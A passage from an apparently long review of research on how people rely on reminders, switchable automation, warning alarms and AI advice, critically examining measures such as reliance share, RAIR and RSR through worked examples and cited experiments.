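Other samples show the same tendency, though its size varies a lot. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, found an average bias of 2.00 points among 63 people who did the standard task in German. Since offers are one point apart, that is about two unnecessary choices of reminders in nine. The largest study, Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, tested 600 people online with a shorter version whose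 offers ran from 2 to 9 points, and found an average bias of 0.52 points. Participants got 59% of the circles right from memory and 96% with reminders. For somebody with those accuracies, reminders earn more points than memory at offers of 7, 8 and 9 points, or three offers in eight, but participants used them on half the trials on average.

An average of 0.52 is small compared with the differences between people. The effect size was 0.21, so scores typically varied by about 2.5 points around that average. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly four people in ten would have used reminders less than they should. People therefore over-rely on reminders on average, as the usual summary says, but the tendency is modest, and many people use them too much while many others use them too little.

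Zheng, Bo and colleagues (2025) report a bias of 0.59 in *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, a brain-imaging study of 34 people. They give a p value of 0.026, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.051, so this small study does little to confirm the bias.

Boldt and colleagues were mainly interested in compulsivity, which they measured with questionnaire items about compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. They expected more compulsive people to set extra reminders as a form of checking, but found that these people were less biased towards reminders. They conclude that compulsive people risk having too little external support for their memory. Their figures don't quite show that, because someone one standard deviation above the average in compulsivity would have a bias about 0.35 points lower, which is still slightly above zero.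 By the standard of this task, that person is better calibrated than the average participant.

### Underconfidence

The best-supported explanation is that people underestimate their own memory. If Ruth believes she'll get 40% of the circles right when she would get 55%, accepting reminders at 5 points will seem worthwhile to her. Less confident people do choose reminders more often, and the review by Gilbert and colleagues describes an experiment in which this held even though confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

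That review also describes an attempt to change confidence directly. Participants got either easy or hard practice trials, and feedback that framed the same performance positively ("Well done") or negatively ("Room for improvement"). Neither changed how much people remembered, but both changed how confident they were, and the more confident they became, the less they used reminders. The group given easy practice and positive feedback became overconfident. If underconfidence alone explained the overuse of reminders, this group should have used them too little. It was less biased than the others but still used them too much.

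Engeler and Gilbert tried to make people's confidence in their memory more accurate instead of simply higher. Half of their 116 participants predicted their score before each of nine forced trials and then learned whether they had guessed too high or too low. The other half did the same trials without predictions or feedback. Untrained participants underestimated their memory by 14.6 percentage points on average, and trained participants by less than one point.

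The untrained group's beliefs implied an indifference point of about 3.9, while their actual accuracy implied about 5.2. Acting on those beliefs would produce a bias of about 1.3, close to the 1.16 they showed, so underconfidence alone could explain this group's bias. But the trained group's beliefs were almost exactly right, and their bias was 1.64 when underconfidence alone would predict a bias near zero. With 58 people in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out that training slightly reduced the bias, but it did show that correcting people's beliefs was not enough to remove it.

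*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* repeated the attempt in 2026 with a shorter training of five predictions and a £1 bonus for participants who scored in the top half. Among 164 people, the average bias was 1.60 without training and 0.81 with it. In a larger experiment with 416 people, however, the average bias was 0.79 without training and 1.13 with the full training, so the training did not reduce bias on the original measure.

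The researchers also calculated how far each person was from their optimum in either direction. If one person's bias is +2 and another's is −2, the average bias is zero but the average distance is 2. That distance fell from 2.42 points without training to 1.99 with it, while people who made predictions without learning their scores barely improved. We would expect this if feedback makes underconfident people rely less on reminders and overconfident people rely on them more. However, the researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and some of the distance comes from imprecision in individual scores. I think the result is promising but needs repeating.

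The same paper points out a problem with earlier studies, several of which report that people who underestimate their memory have a larger reminder bias, with correlations between −0.2 and −0.4. Underconfidence and reminder bias are both calculated from the same estimate of memory accuracy, so luck alone can produce a correlation. Someone who happens to do well on the forced memory trials looks more underconfident, because they did better than they predicted, and also more biased, because their optimal indifference point rises. The researchers therefore tested whether confidence predicted people's choices after allowing for their accuracy. It did among the 82 untrained people in the first experiment and in all four groups of the larger one. Confidence is therefore linked to reminder use, but the published correlations are a poor guide to how strongly.

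### Effort, certainty and habit

People may choose reminders because remembering ten instructions is tiring. A 2020 experiment tested this by paying some participants according to their score, which reduced their bias toward reminders but did not eliminate it. Gilbert and colleagues take this as a sign that people were avoiding effort, since money makes effort worthwhile but shouldn't change what people believe about their memory. That is plausible, but payment also gives people a reason to think harder about which option scores more.

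If effort is part of the cause, the bias toward reminders is probably not entirely a mistake. Engeler and Gilbert paid participants $7.50 regardless of their score, so someone who took reminders at 4 points had an easier half-hour and lost only points. The task's benchmark counts points but not effort, so some of what researchers record as over-reliance may be a reasonable trade of points for less effort.

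People might also be willing to give up some points for certainty. Ruth can expect 55 points from memory on a typical trial, but she might easily get 40 or 70. With reminders at 5 points per circle, she gets 50 every time. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a slightly better average, but tend to gamble when the same choice involves losses. Fröscher and colleagues therefore reworded the task. In their first experiment, with 141 people, one group earned points as usual and the other could only lose them, by forgetting circles or using reminders. In a second, with 300 people, everyone did the task both ways with identical stakes, so an offer of 7 points per circle with reminders became a loss of 3 from the 10 already credited.

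The loss wording cut the bias from 2.00 to 0.81 in the first experiment and from 1.28 to 0.58 in the second, where participants also earned money for every point. If people simply had a stable preference for certainty, they would have made the same choices when only the wording changed, so at least part of the bias in the second experiment is hard to defend as a preference. The loss wording may have made people more willing to gamble, as Fröscher and colleagues suggest, or it may have made it easier to notice what they gave up by using reminders, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

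| Experiment | People | What changed | Average bias without it | Average bias with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fröscher and colleagues, separate groups | 141 | Points lost instead of earned | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Fröscher and colleagues, same people twice | 300 | Wording in terms of losses | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Engeler and Gilbert | 116 | Nine predictions with feedback | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* | 164 | Five predictions with feedback | 1.60 | 0.81 |
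| Same paper, larger experiment | 416 in four groups | Five predictions with feedback | 0.79 | 1.13 |

Habit also affects the choice. In an experiment described in the review, Scarampi and Gilbert made people use either memory or reminders for one phase and then let them choose. People tended to carry on with whatever they had been made to do. This could explain why a pattern of reliance lasts, but not why people on average lean towards reminders. Engeler and Gilbert's participants had just done five trials from memory and four with reminders, ending on memory, so a habit from the session should have pushed them slightly towards memory. They could still have arrived with a habit of using reminders, formed over years of using phones and calendars.

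Only one intervention has removed the bias. Gilbert and colleagues told some participants which option was likely to earn them more points, and those participants were no longer biased on average. This counts against effort as the main cause, because the advice didn't make remembering any easier, although some people may have taken it as an instruction. The finding may also explain why training on confidence has had mixed results. A person who knows that they remember 55% of the circles still has to use that to decide about an offer of 5 points, and the advice did that step for them.

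### From circles to everyday reminders

People give up far more for a reminder in this task than in ordinary life. Participants who take reminders lose between 10% and 90% of the reward for each circle, whereas Ruth needs about ten seconds to set a phone reminder to pay a friend back. Suppose she would forget 45% of such payments without a reminder and 5% with one, roughly the laboratory error rates, and would give up ten minutes to avoid the embarrassment of forgetting. The reminder is then worth four minutes to her on average. She should set one for almost everything she might plausibly forget, and skip it only for things like going to work. A bias of one or two points in the circles task therefore doesn't show that she sets too many.

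The task also lasts only seconds from instruction to action, whereas people set real reminders for things hours or weeks away. Some evidence suggests this difference matters less than it seems. In Gilbert's 2015 study, participants could earn small bonuses by visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Doing better with the circles correlated weakly with collecting more bonuses, but none of the other memory tests he tried predicted the bonuses as well. This result is about how well people remember, not how well they choose when to use reminders. *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions* tested that choice over different delays. People set more reminders when the delay was longer, and the increase was greatest among those whose confidence dropped most, whether or not their memory had actually got worse.

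Participants also choose for a whole trial at a time. They can't set reminders for only the three circles they are least sure of and remember the other seven, which would be closer to how people use a shopping list. The reminder bias therefore measures only whether someone uses reminders at the wrong rate, and a person who picks the wrong things to write down could still show no bias. The task also prompts participants to choose every time. In an experiment by Boldt and Gilbert that the review describes, people who had to think of using reminders themselves did so less than people who had been told about the strategy. Outside the laboratory, under-reliance may often come from never considering a reminder.

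Reminders in these experiments hardly ever fail, and they look slightly more dependable in the analysis because researchers exclude anyone who scores below 70% with them. A moved circle is at the wrong edge only if the participant put it there, so nobody has to decide whether to trust it. Real reminders can go off while people are driving, or not go off because the battery is flat. *Let it go*, a study of reminders that people trust, notes that when a reminder might fail, it makes sense to keep the intention in mind as well. In its experiment, people with reminders remembered more than those in the comparison condition but thought about what they had to do just as often, so they were still doing part of the job themselves.

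## Experiments with automation that people can switch on and off

In the circles task, people choose between memory and reminders once per trial, so researchers can count their choices. But people can switch cruise control or an autopilot on or off at any second, so there are no separate choices to count. Researchers who study this kind of automation usually measure time instead, and calculate the reliance share as the fraction of a session during which the automation is on.

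### Reliance as a share of time

If the automation has been on for k stretches lasting d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₖ, the share at time t is

R(t) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ t

A stretch that is still under way counts up to time t. Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes in a driving simulator with cruise control.

| Time | What Ruth does | Minutes engaged so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Switches it on | 0 | 0% |
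| 3 minutes | Switches it off | 2 | 67% |
| 4 minutes | Switches it on again | 2 | 50% |
| 9 minutes | Switches it off | 7 | 78% |
| 10 minutes | Finishes the drive | 7 | 70% |

Ruth's share for the whole drive is 70%, but it would be the same whether she used cruise control for a single stretch of seven minutes or for forty short ones. The figure also changes slowly in a long session, because it averages over everything since the start. Suppose Ruth used cruise control for 42 minutes of the first hour of a drive, saw it brake late, and drove the next ten minutes by hand. Her share would still be 60%, although she had stopped using it.

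Her benchmark depends on the route. If cruise control drives better than she does on the motorway and worse in town, and she spends 50 minutes on the motorway and 10 in town, her benchmark is 83%. The researcher can work this out in a simulator because they choose the route, but it is much harder with driver assistance on real roads.

### Trust against self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or take over by hand. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Neville Moray, who supervised the work, published the main result in 1994 under the same title. Operators generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control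 when the reverse was true.

Lee also needed a third factor, individual bias, which is a person's tendency to favour manual or automatic control regardless of their ratings. Two operators might both trust a controller slightly more than themselves, but one might still prefer to do the job by hand. In a later experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Together, trust, self-confidence and bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Lee used a time-series model, which can predict each value in a sequence partly from earlier ones, so some of this fit may come from people carrying on as before. The effect of a fault on trust was also spread over several trials.

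Operators' reliance on automation could be badly miscalibrated. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied what operators did before severe accidents in a simulated plant. When a disturbance made manual control harder, very few switched to automatic control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible. We can tell that the operators who kept manual control were under-reliant because the researchers knew which controls the disturbance had affected.

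In a related study of the same kind of plant, Muir and Moray (1996) reported that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates but found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. Their participants also used automatic control more than manual control. The replication examined where trust comes from, so it doesn't contradict the finding that trust and self-confidence together predict use, which still needed testing on other tasks and with more people.

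### What happens when the task gets harder

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three such experiments. In the first, about 150 students watched a picture of a lorry filling with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. At the same time, they matched package codes on the other half of the screen. An aid signalled when to dispatch the lorry and was right on 13 of 15 trials. After working with and without the aid, the students chose whether to have it on for the next block of trials. They made this choice twice, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

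Students who never switched the aid on had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid. This gap was smaller among those who used it once and smallest among those who used it both times, which agrees with Lee and Moray. Trust alone was lower among students who never used the aid, but it did not differ between those who used it once and those who used it twice.

Harder codes made the students worse at both jobs. They dispatched 57% of lorries on time instead of 63%, and they rated the work as more demanding. But they were about as confident as before, and their use of the aid didn't change significantly. The students apparently didn't notice that they were doing worse, or didn't blame themselves for it.

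Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only after the students had worked through the block they had chosen, so that the questions wouldn't influence the choice. But using the aid for a block may increase trust in it, so the choice may have affected the ratings as well as the other way round.

The other two experiments used a game in which the player has to identify which of several ships is hunting or shadowing their own. A machine-learning aid highlights the suspects. In the first version, 50 people recruited online played against 5 to 20 other ships. They got 26% of trials right alone and 43% with the aid, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had left it on. People who did worse alone switched it on about as often as those who did better (the correlation between accuracy alone and use of the aid was 0.007).

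Thirteen of the 50 participants did worse with the aid than without it. For some of them, leaving it off may have been the right choice, but with only 16 trials of each kind, many of the thirteen may have done worse by chance. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with use of the aid at 0.27, just short of statistical significance.

In the last experiment, 86 people used the aid on 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Their trust in the aid was about the same throughout, but their self-confidence was about a third lower with 28 ships than with 2. Difficulty therefore affected use, unlike in the lorry task. One possible reason is that the aid helped with the task that became harder, whereas in the lorry task only the codes became harder, and the aid didn't help with those.

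Patton writes in the abstract that perceived workload influenced use of the automation, but the evidence for this is weak. Patton tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed by showing some people 2 ships first and others 28, but both groups rated 15 ships about equally hard. In a regression that included all the measures, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, while trust, perceived difficulty and perceived workload did not.

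Overall, trust minus self-confidence accounted for about 10% of the variation in use, and for almost none when there were only two ships. This is far below Lee's 60.9–86.5%, but Lee followed the same operators from trial to trial and allowed for each person's bias, while Patton mostly compared different people. A person's switching may closely follow changes in their own trust and confidence, even if comparing ratings between people hardly helps predict who uses the aid more.

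### Alarms and silence

Some automation only gives warnings. People can follow a smoke detector by leaving the house when it sounds and by staying in bed when it doesn't. Researchers on warning systems call acting on an alarm "compliance" and staying passive while the alarm is silent "reliance". This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the one used so far, so "relying on silence" is clearer. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) favour "compliance" and "reliance" because the terms describe only what people do, without assuming anything about trust.

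People have reason to doubt a smoke detector's alarms if it often goes off for burnt toast, and to doubt its silence if it sometimes misses a fire, so two detectors that make equally many mistakes can call for opposite behaviour.

*Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people adjust in this way, with 60 younger and 60 older adults in a simulated harvester. For an hour, participants used arrow keys to keep a drifting square away from the edges of a box, while a collision alarm warned them of deer. They could see outside only while holding down the space bar, which disabled the arrow keys. Each press was therefore a check on the alarm that took attention from the other task. The full procedure is in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006).

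The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each. The alarm system was wrong on 11 of them, so it was 95.4% reliable for all participants. Its errors were ten false alarms and one missed deer for half the participants, and one false alarm and ten missed deer for the other half.

| Type of system | Alarms | False alarms | Silent events | Silent events with a deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 60 | 10 (1 in 6) | 180 | 1 (1 in 180) |
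| Mostly misses | 51 | 1 (1 in 51) | 189 | 10 (1 in 19) |

False alarms and misses produced opposite patterns of over- and under-reliance. People whose system gave false alarms checked more when the alarm sounded and less when it was silent, and people whose system missed deer did the reverse. These patterns took time to form. In one false-alarm group of ten younger adults, nearly everyone checked during silence at the start, but only about two in ten still did after half an hour. In the matching group whose system missed deer, about two-thirds were still checking during silence. Older adults took longer to adjust.

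People whose system missed deer relied on alarms more than the other group did, but a single reliance share for the whole hour would have hidden this. Because the alarm was silent for roughly three-quarters of the session, they checked more in total and looked less reliant overall.

The last error was always of a different type from the earlier ones, either a missed deer after ten false alarms or a false alarm after ten missed deer. Only 12.1% of people caught it, compared with 54% for the other errors, because most participants had stopped checking the cases where it occurred. These figures include 20 people with farming experience who did the same task.

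People who missed the error were over-reliant if judged by outcome, but many of them were behaving sensibly given the payoffs. An undetected error lost them one acre of crop, as did leaving the square at the edge of its box for a total of 15 seconds. A press of the space bar lasted 0.87 seconds on average, so 17 checks would lose about one acre even if the square sat at the edge during every press. Checking alarms was therefore well worthwhile for people whose system gave false alarms, since one check in six would catch an error. During silence, they needed about 180 checks to catch one. The square took more than a second to drift to the edge, so a very skilled player could time checks to lose almost nothing and might still have gained by checking everything. Most people were not that skilled, and would have lost more crop by neglecting the square than they saved from the deer.

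Trust ratings matched this behaviour only roughly. People who trusted the system more checked it less on average, but older adults reported more trust than younger adults and checked its alarms more often. People also rated their trust lower when all the errors came in the second half hour than when the same number came in the first, presumably because they gave the ratings at the end.

Error type also matters for automation that doesn't sound alarms. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports experiments with 208 and 163 participants in which error type affected how people used an automated weather forecast.

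### Always, never and the average

The harvester results describe groups of people whose behaviour changed over an hour, whereas Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, looked at what each person did as they gained experience. The 41 participants, all university students, steered a simulated drone by keeping a circle on a target, and also looked for people in sets of four photographs. The two tasks were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. An aid labelled each set "danger" or "safe", and participants could accept the label without looking at the photographs or switch displays to check. Over 100 trials, 70% of the aid's "danger" labels and 84% of its "safe" labels were correct.

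On average, participants followed the aid more as the trials went on. They acted on 29% of alarms without checking in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. For silences, the share rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages moved towards the aid's accuracy, as though people were probability matching.

Schuler and Yang counted how many people almost always or almost never followed the aid without checking, meaning more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. By the last 25 trials, 31 of the 41 people were at one of these extremes for alarms, with about half at each end, so the average of 54% described at most ten people. Help designed for a typical user who follows half the alarms would not suit people at either extreme.

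Most people who changed their behaviour moved towards "always" following the alarms without checking. At the start, only 4 people followed nearly all alarms this way, while 19 ignored nearly all of them or checked first. By the end, the first group had grown to 16 and the second had shrunk to 15, but that decrease was not significant. So people who ended up at "never" had often started there.

A person who can't tell good advice from bad should either always follow it or never follow it, as Tom should with his recycling, so extreme behaviour isn't in itself a mistake. In this task, the extremes may also have saved effort. Tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 out of 250 as participants spent more time on that display, while scores for finding people stayed about the same. Practice probably explains some of the gain. "Always" and "never" can't both be best for people with the same skills, though,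 and we can't say which participants were miscalibrated without knowing how quickly and accurately each one checked.

Averages over time have the same problem. If someone ignores an aid for the first half of a session and follows it on every trial in the second half, their average rate of use is 50%, although they never used it at that rate.

### Three ways to measure use in a simulated cockpit

The share of time that automation is on doesn't show whether a person thought of using it or only accepted a suggestion. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured the two separately with 17 US Army aviators. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators had to monitor a system, deal with communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could switch on automation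 for any of these tasks at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on a task dropped too low. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

The researchers recorded how long the automation was engaged, whether aviators switched it on unprompted (delegation), and whether they switched it on after a prompt (compliance). Compliance here means accepting an offer of help rather than acting on an alarm.

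Aviators switched the automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 of 68 for communications and 24 of 68 for monitoring. Their use of prompts didn't depend on the type of job, but they were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Automation tended to stay on longer when aviators had switched it on unprompted than when they had done so after a prompt.

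Aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and their trust in this automation after each one. Those with a higher general tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings after the trials. Neither rating predicted how long the automation was engaged, whether aviators switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted prompts. How often they said they used automation in general didn't predict their behaviour either.

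The study had only 17 participants, so a simple correlation between trust and use would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach statistical significance. Patton's strongest overall correlation was 0.32. The study therefore can't show that trust has no effect, but it does show that an attitude questionnaire is a poor substitute for a log of what people did.

The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They may have failed to adjust, but they had only five minutes per trial to notice the difference while doing three other jobs. Using it equally could also be reasonable if even the less reliable automation did better than a busy aviator. On average, task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation on. Since aviators chose when to use it, part of this difference may reflect who used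 it and when, rather than the automation's effect.

More time with the automation engaged didn't make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching it. Similarly, Lee found that operators in the pasteurisation plant monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. Two people can therefore both have automation on 70% of the time while one reads a message and the other watches every movement, ready to take over.

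The prompts also make the share harder to interpret. Suppose Tom never thinks of using the automation but accepts every prompt, while Ruth switches it on herself whenever she needs it. If the prompts come often enough, both will have it on for 70% of the session. If the designer removes the prompts, Tom's share will fall to zero and Ruth's will stay the same.

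## Experiments in which people accept or reject a system's advice

Researchers who study advice ask for a person's own answer first, because a record of when people switched automation on doesn't show what they would have done without it. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the system's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Psychologists had already used this two-step procedure to study how people take advice from each other.

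In a one-step experiment, the participant sees the question and the system's answer together and answers once. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if the participant's answer matches the system's, the researcher can't tell whether the system persuaded the participant or the participant already thought the same.

In Tom's recycling example, the assistant is right on 80 of 100 items, Tom is right on 60, and their mistakes are independent. If the assistant's answers are on the screen but Tom never looks at them, his answers will still match 48 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones, because each question is yes or no. In a one-step experiment, a researcher would record that he accepted 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%, which looks like over-reliance even though the assistant had no effect on him.

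### One hundred decisions

Now suppose Tom writes down his own answer to each item before looking at the assistant's. On the 32 items where only the assistant is right, he switches to its answer 24 times. On the 12 items where only he is right, he keeps his own answer 6 times. When the two agree, he doesn't change his answer.

| Before Tom sees the advice | Items | Ends with the assistant's answer | Keeps a different answer | Right in the end |
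|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 48 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Only the assistant is right | 32 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Only Tom is right | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both are wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 14 | 78 |

Researchers commonly calculate four figures from data like these.

agreement fraction = final answers that match the system's ÷ all decisions = 86 ÷ 100 = 86%

switch fraction = switches to the system's answer ÷ decisions where the first answer differed from it = 30 ÷ 44 = 68%

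RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ decisions where the person was wrong and the system right = 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ decisions where the person was right and the system wrong = 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50

The agreement fraction makes Tom look more dependent than he is, because he reached 56 of the 86 matching answers by himself. The switch fraction, which is the same as Guo and colleagues' reliance level, leaves those out but counts good and bad switches alike. Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR (relative AI reliance) and RSR (relative self-reliance) to separate good switches from bad ones. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Someone who switches on a random 70% of disagreements can expect a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.3. The two figures add up to about 1 however often someone switches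 blindly, so Tom's total of 1.25 means he has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Tom still does worse than the assistant. Its advice raises his accuracy from 60% to 78%, but he would have got 80% by copying every answer. He overrides 6 of the 12 wrong recommendations but also 8 of the 32 right ones. To beat the assistant, he would need to accept 27 right recommendations instead of 24, or override 9 wrong ones instead of 6. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the final accuracy is higher than both the person's accuracy alone and the system's. By that standard Tom's reliance is not appropriate, although the advice helped him a lot.

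RAIR and RSR are also calculated from fewer decisions than they appear to be. Tom's RSR comes from 12 items, and if his true rate of holding firm were 50%, chance alone could easily give him a score between about 0.2 and 0.8. In most experiments, each person answers far fewer than a hundred questions, so the scores can describe groups but rarely individuals.

### Three names for the same decision

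Raees and Papangelis found three ways of measuring reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments take what they call the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice and ignores the first answer. Ten take the appropriateness view, which uses RAIR and RSR. Two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to show whether a system's influence improves or worsens people's decisions.

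| Tom at first | Assistant | Tom finally | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
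| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, Tom is over-reliant on the eight items that he and the assistant both get wrong, although he made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The 24 items where good advice corrected him count as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. That term is odd, because the advice is meant to correct his mistakes.

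Different formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. The traditional formula divides Tom's errors by the number of wrong recommendations or the number of right ones. RAIR and RSR use smaller denominators, and the definitions in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divide by all 44 disagreements.

| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 14 of 20, 70% | 8 of 80, 10% |
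| Only cases where the person's first answer was right, or wrong (1 − RSR, 1 − RAIR) | 6 of 12, 50% | 8 of 32, 25% |
| All disagreements | 6 of 44, 14% | 8 of 44, 18% |

Tom clearly over-relies on the advice in the top row, but in the bottom row he rejects good advice slightly more often than he accepts bad advice. All three methods are in current use. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with German listings, measures how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, as in the top row. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AIs at once, uses the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR. Because an "over-reliance rate" can have different denominators, readers need to check the denominator before comparing rates.

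Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. In nearly half of the studies, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. This lack of expertise matters most for RSR, since people need to know something about a subject to keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

### Do explanations help?

Schemmer and colleagues used the two-step design to test whether an AI's explanations help people choose. About 200 participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and earned 12 cents for each right answer. After giving their own answer, half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced that verdict. RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it. RSR was 72% without it and 69% with it, a difference well within chance.

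The researchers conclude that highlighting reduced under-reliance without making people more likely to accept bad advice. They may be right, but the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). They also take the 72% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice, but the group without highlighting also rejected 70% of right advice, so the 72% mostly shows how seldom people changed their minds. With highlighting, people gave up 39% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones, so they were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

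It's also not clear that these people relied on the AI too little. It was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was right on exactly eight, because they needed enough bad advice to study. Participants got about 55% of those reviews right alone, so anyone unable to tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore the AI. Participants didn't know how accurate it was, so their caution may have been excessive for the accuracy they expected but sensible for its actual accuracy on these reviews.

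People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they took more good advice and more bad advice, as one would expect if trust made them more willing to switch in general. The highlighting didn't change how much people trusted the AI.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds a third step. Participants answer alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing its explanation, so the researchers can measure how the explanation affects people who have already considered the advice. The experiment had only 27 participants, who each solved up to 16 visual puzzles.

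### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examined whether people reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability. It focused on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at something to overestimate how well they do. The 249 participants answered four-option logic questions in two steps, with an AI that was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by how that estimate compared with their actual score.

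| Average on the first six questions | Underestimated themselves | Accurate | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The 101 people who overestimated themselves accepted less than a third of the advice they disagreed with. They would have got 67% right by copying the AI, so they were under-reliant on these questions.

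It is less clear that overestimating themselves was the cause. Participants estimated their score after seeing the advice, and rejecting good advice lowers that score. Suppose two people each guess that they got four answers right. One accepts two good recommendations and does get four right, while the other rejects them and gets two. Only the second person counts as overestimating, and only because they rejected the advice. He and colleagues could have avoided this by comparing people's estimates with their scores on their first answers.

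The RSR of 0.27 is also hard to believe, because people who switch to the system's answer in only 32% of disagreements should keep most of their right answers. Each batch of six contained only two wrong recommendations, so many participants never started with a right answer when the recommendation was wrong. The most likely explanation is that the analysis scored those participants as zero.

Half the participants took a tutorial between the first six questions and a second set of six. They answered four practice questions and learned which answers were right and why their wrong answers were wrong. Afterward, they estimated their own scores more accurately. Among those who had overestimated themselves, RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and RSR from 0.29 to 0.52, though neither change met the study's strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated themselves, RAIR fell from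 0.68 to 0.45 and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30.

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing them one of its errors. Chance could also explain the result. Some people may have underestimated themselves in the first batch because they scored well by luck, and their scores would then have tended to fall in the second batch with or without a tutorial. By the same reasoning, people who were unlucky in the first batch would tend to improve. The researchers compared each group's results before and after the tutorial, but not with those of similar people who had no tutorial. Across all participants, those who had the tutorial did not do significantly better in the second batch than those who did not.

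### Clinicians

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed data from four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and could then change their own. They report a total of 330 clinicians, but their figures for the four studies add up to 314. The clinicians looked for knee injuries in MRI scans, read heart traces (ECGs), looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, or watched short endoscopy videos of the bowel.

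The researchers argue that agreement is a poor sign of influence and propose several measures to replace it. The influence index is the clinician's agreement with the AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, each corrected for chance agreement. If half of Tom's hundred items are recyclable and neither he nor the assistant leans towards yes or no, his index is 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60. The self-anchoring measure covers cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, and is above 1 if they rejected the advice more often than they took it. Tom's is about 0.3.

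| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
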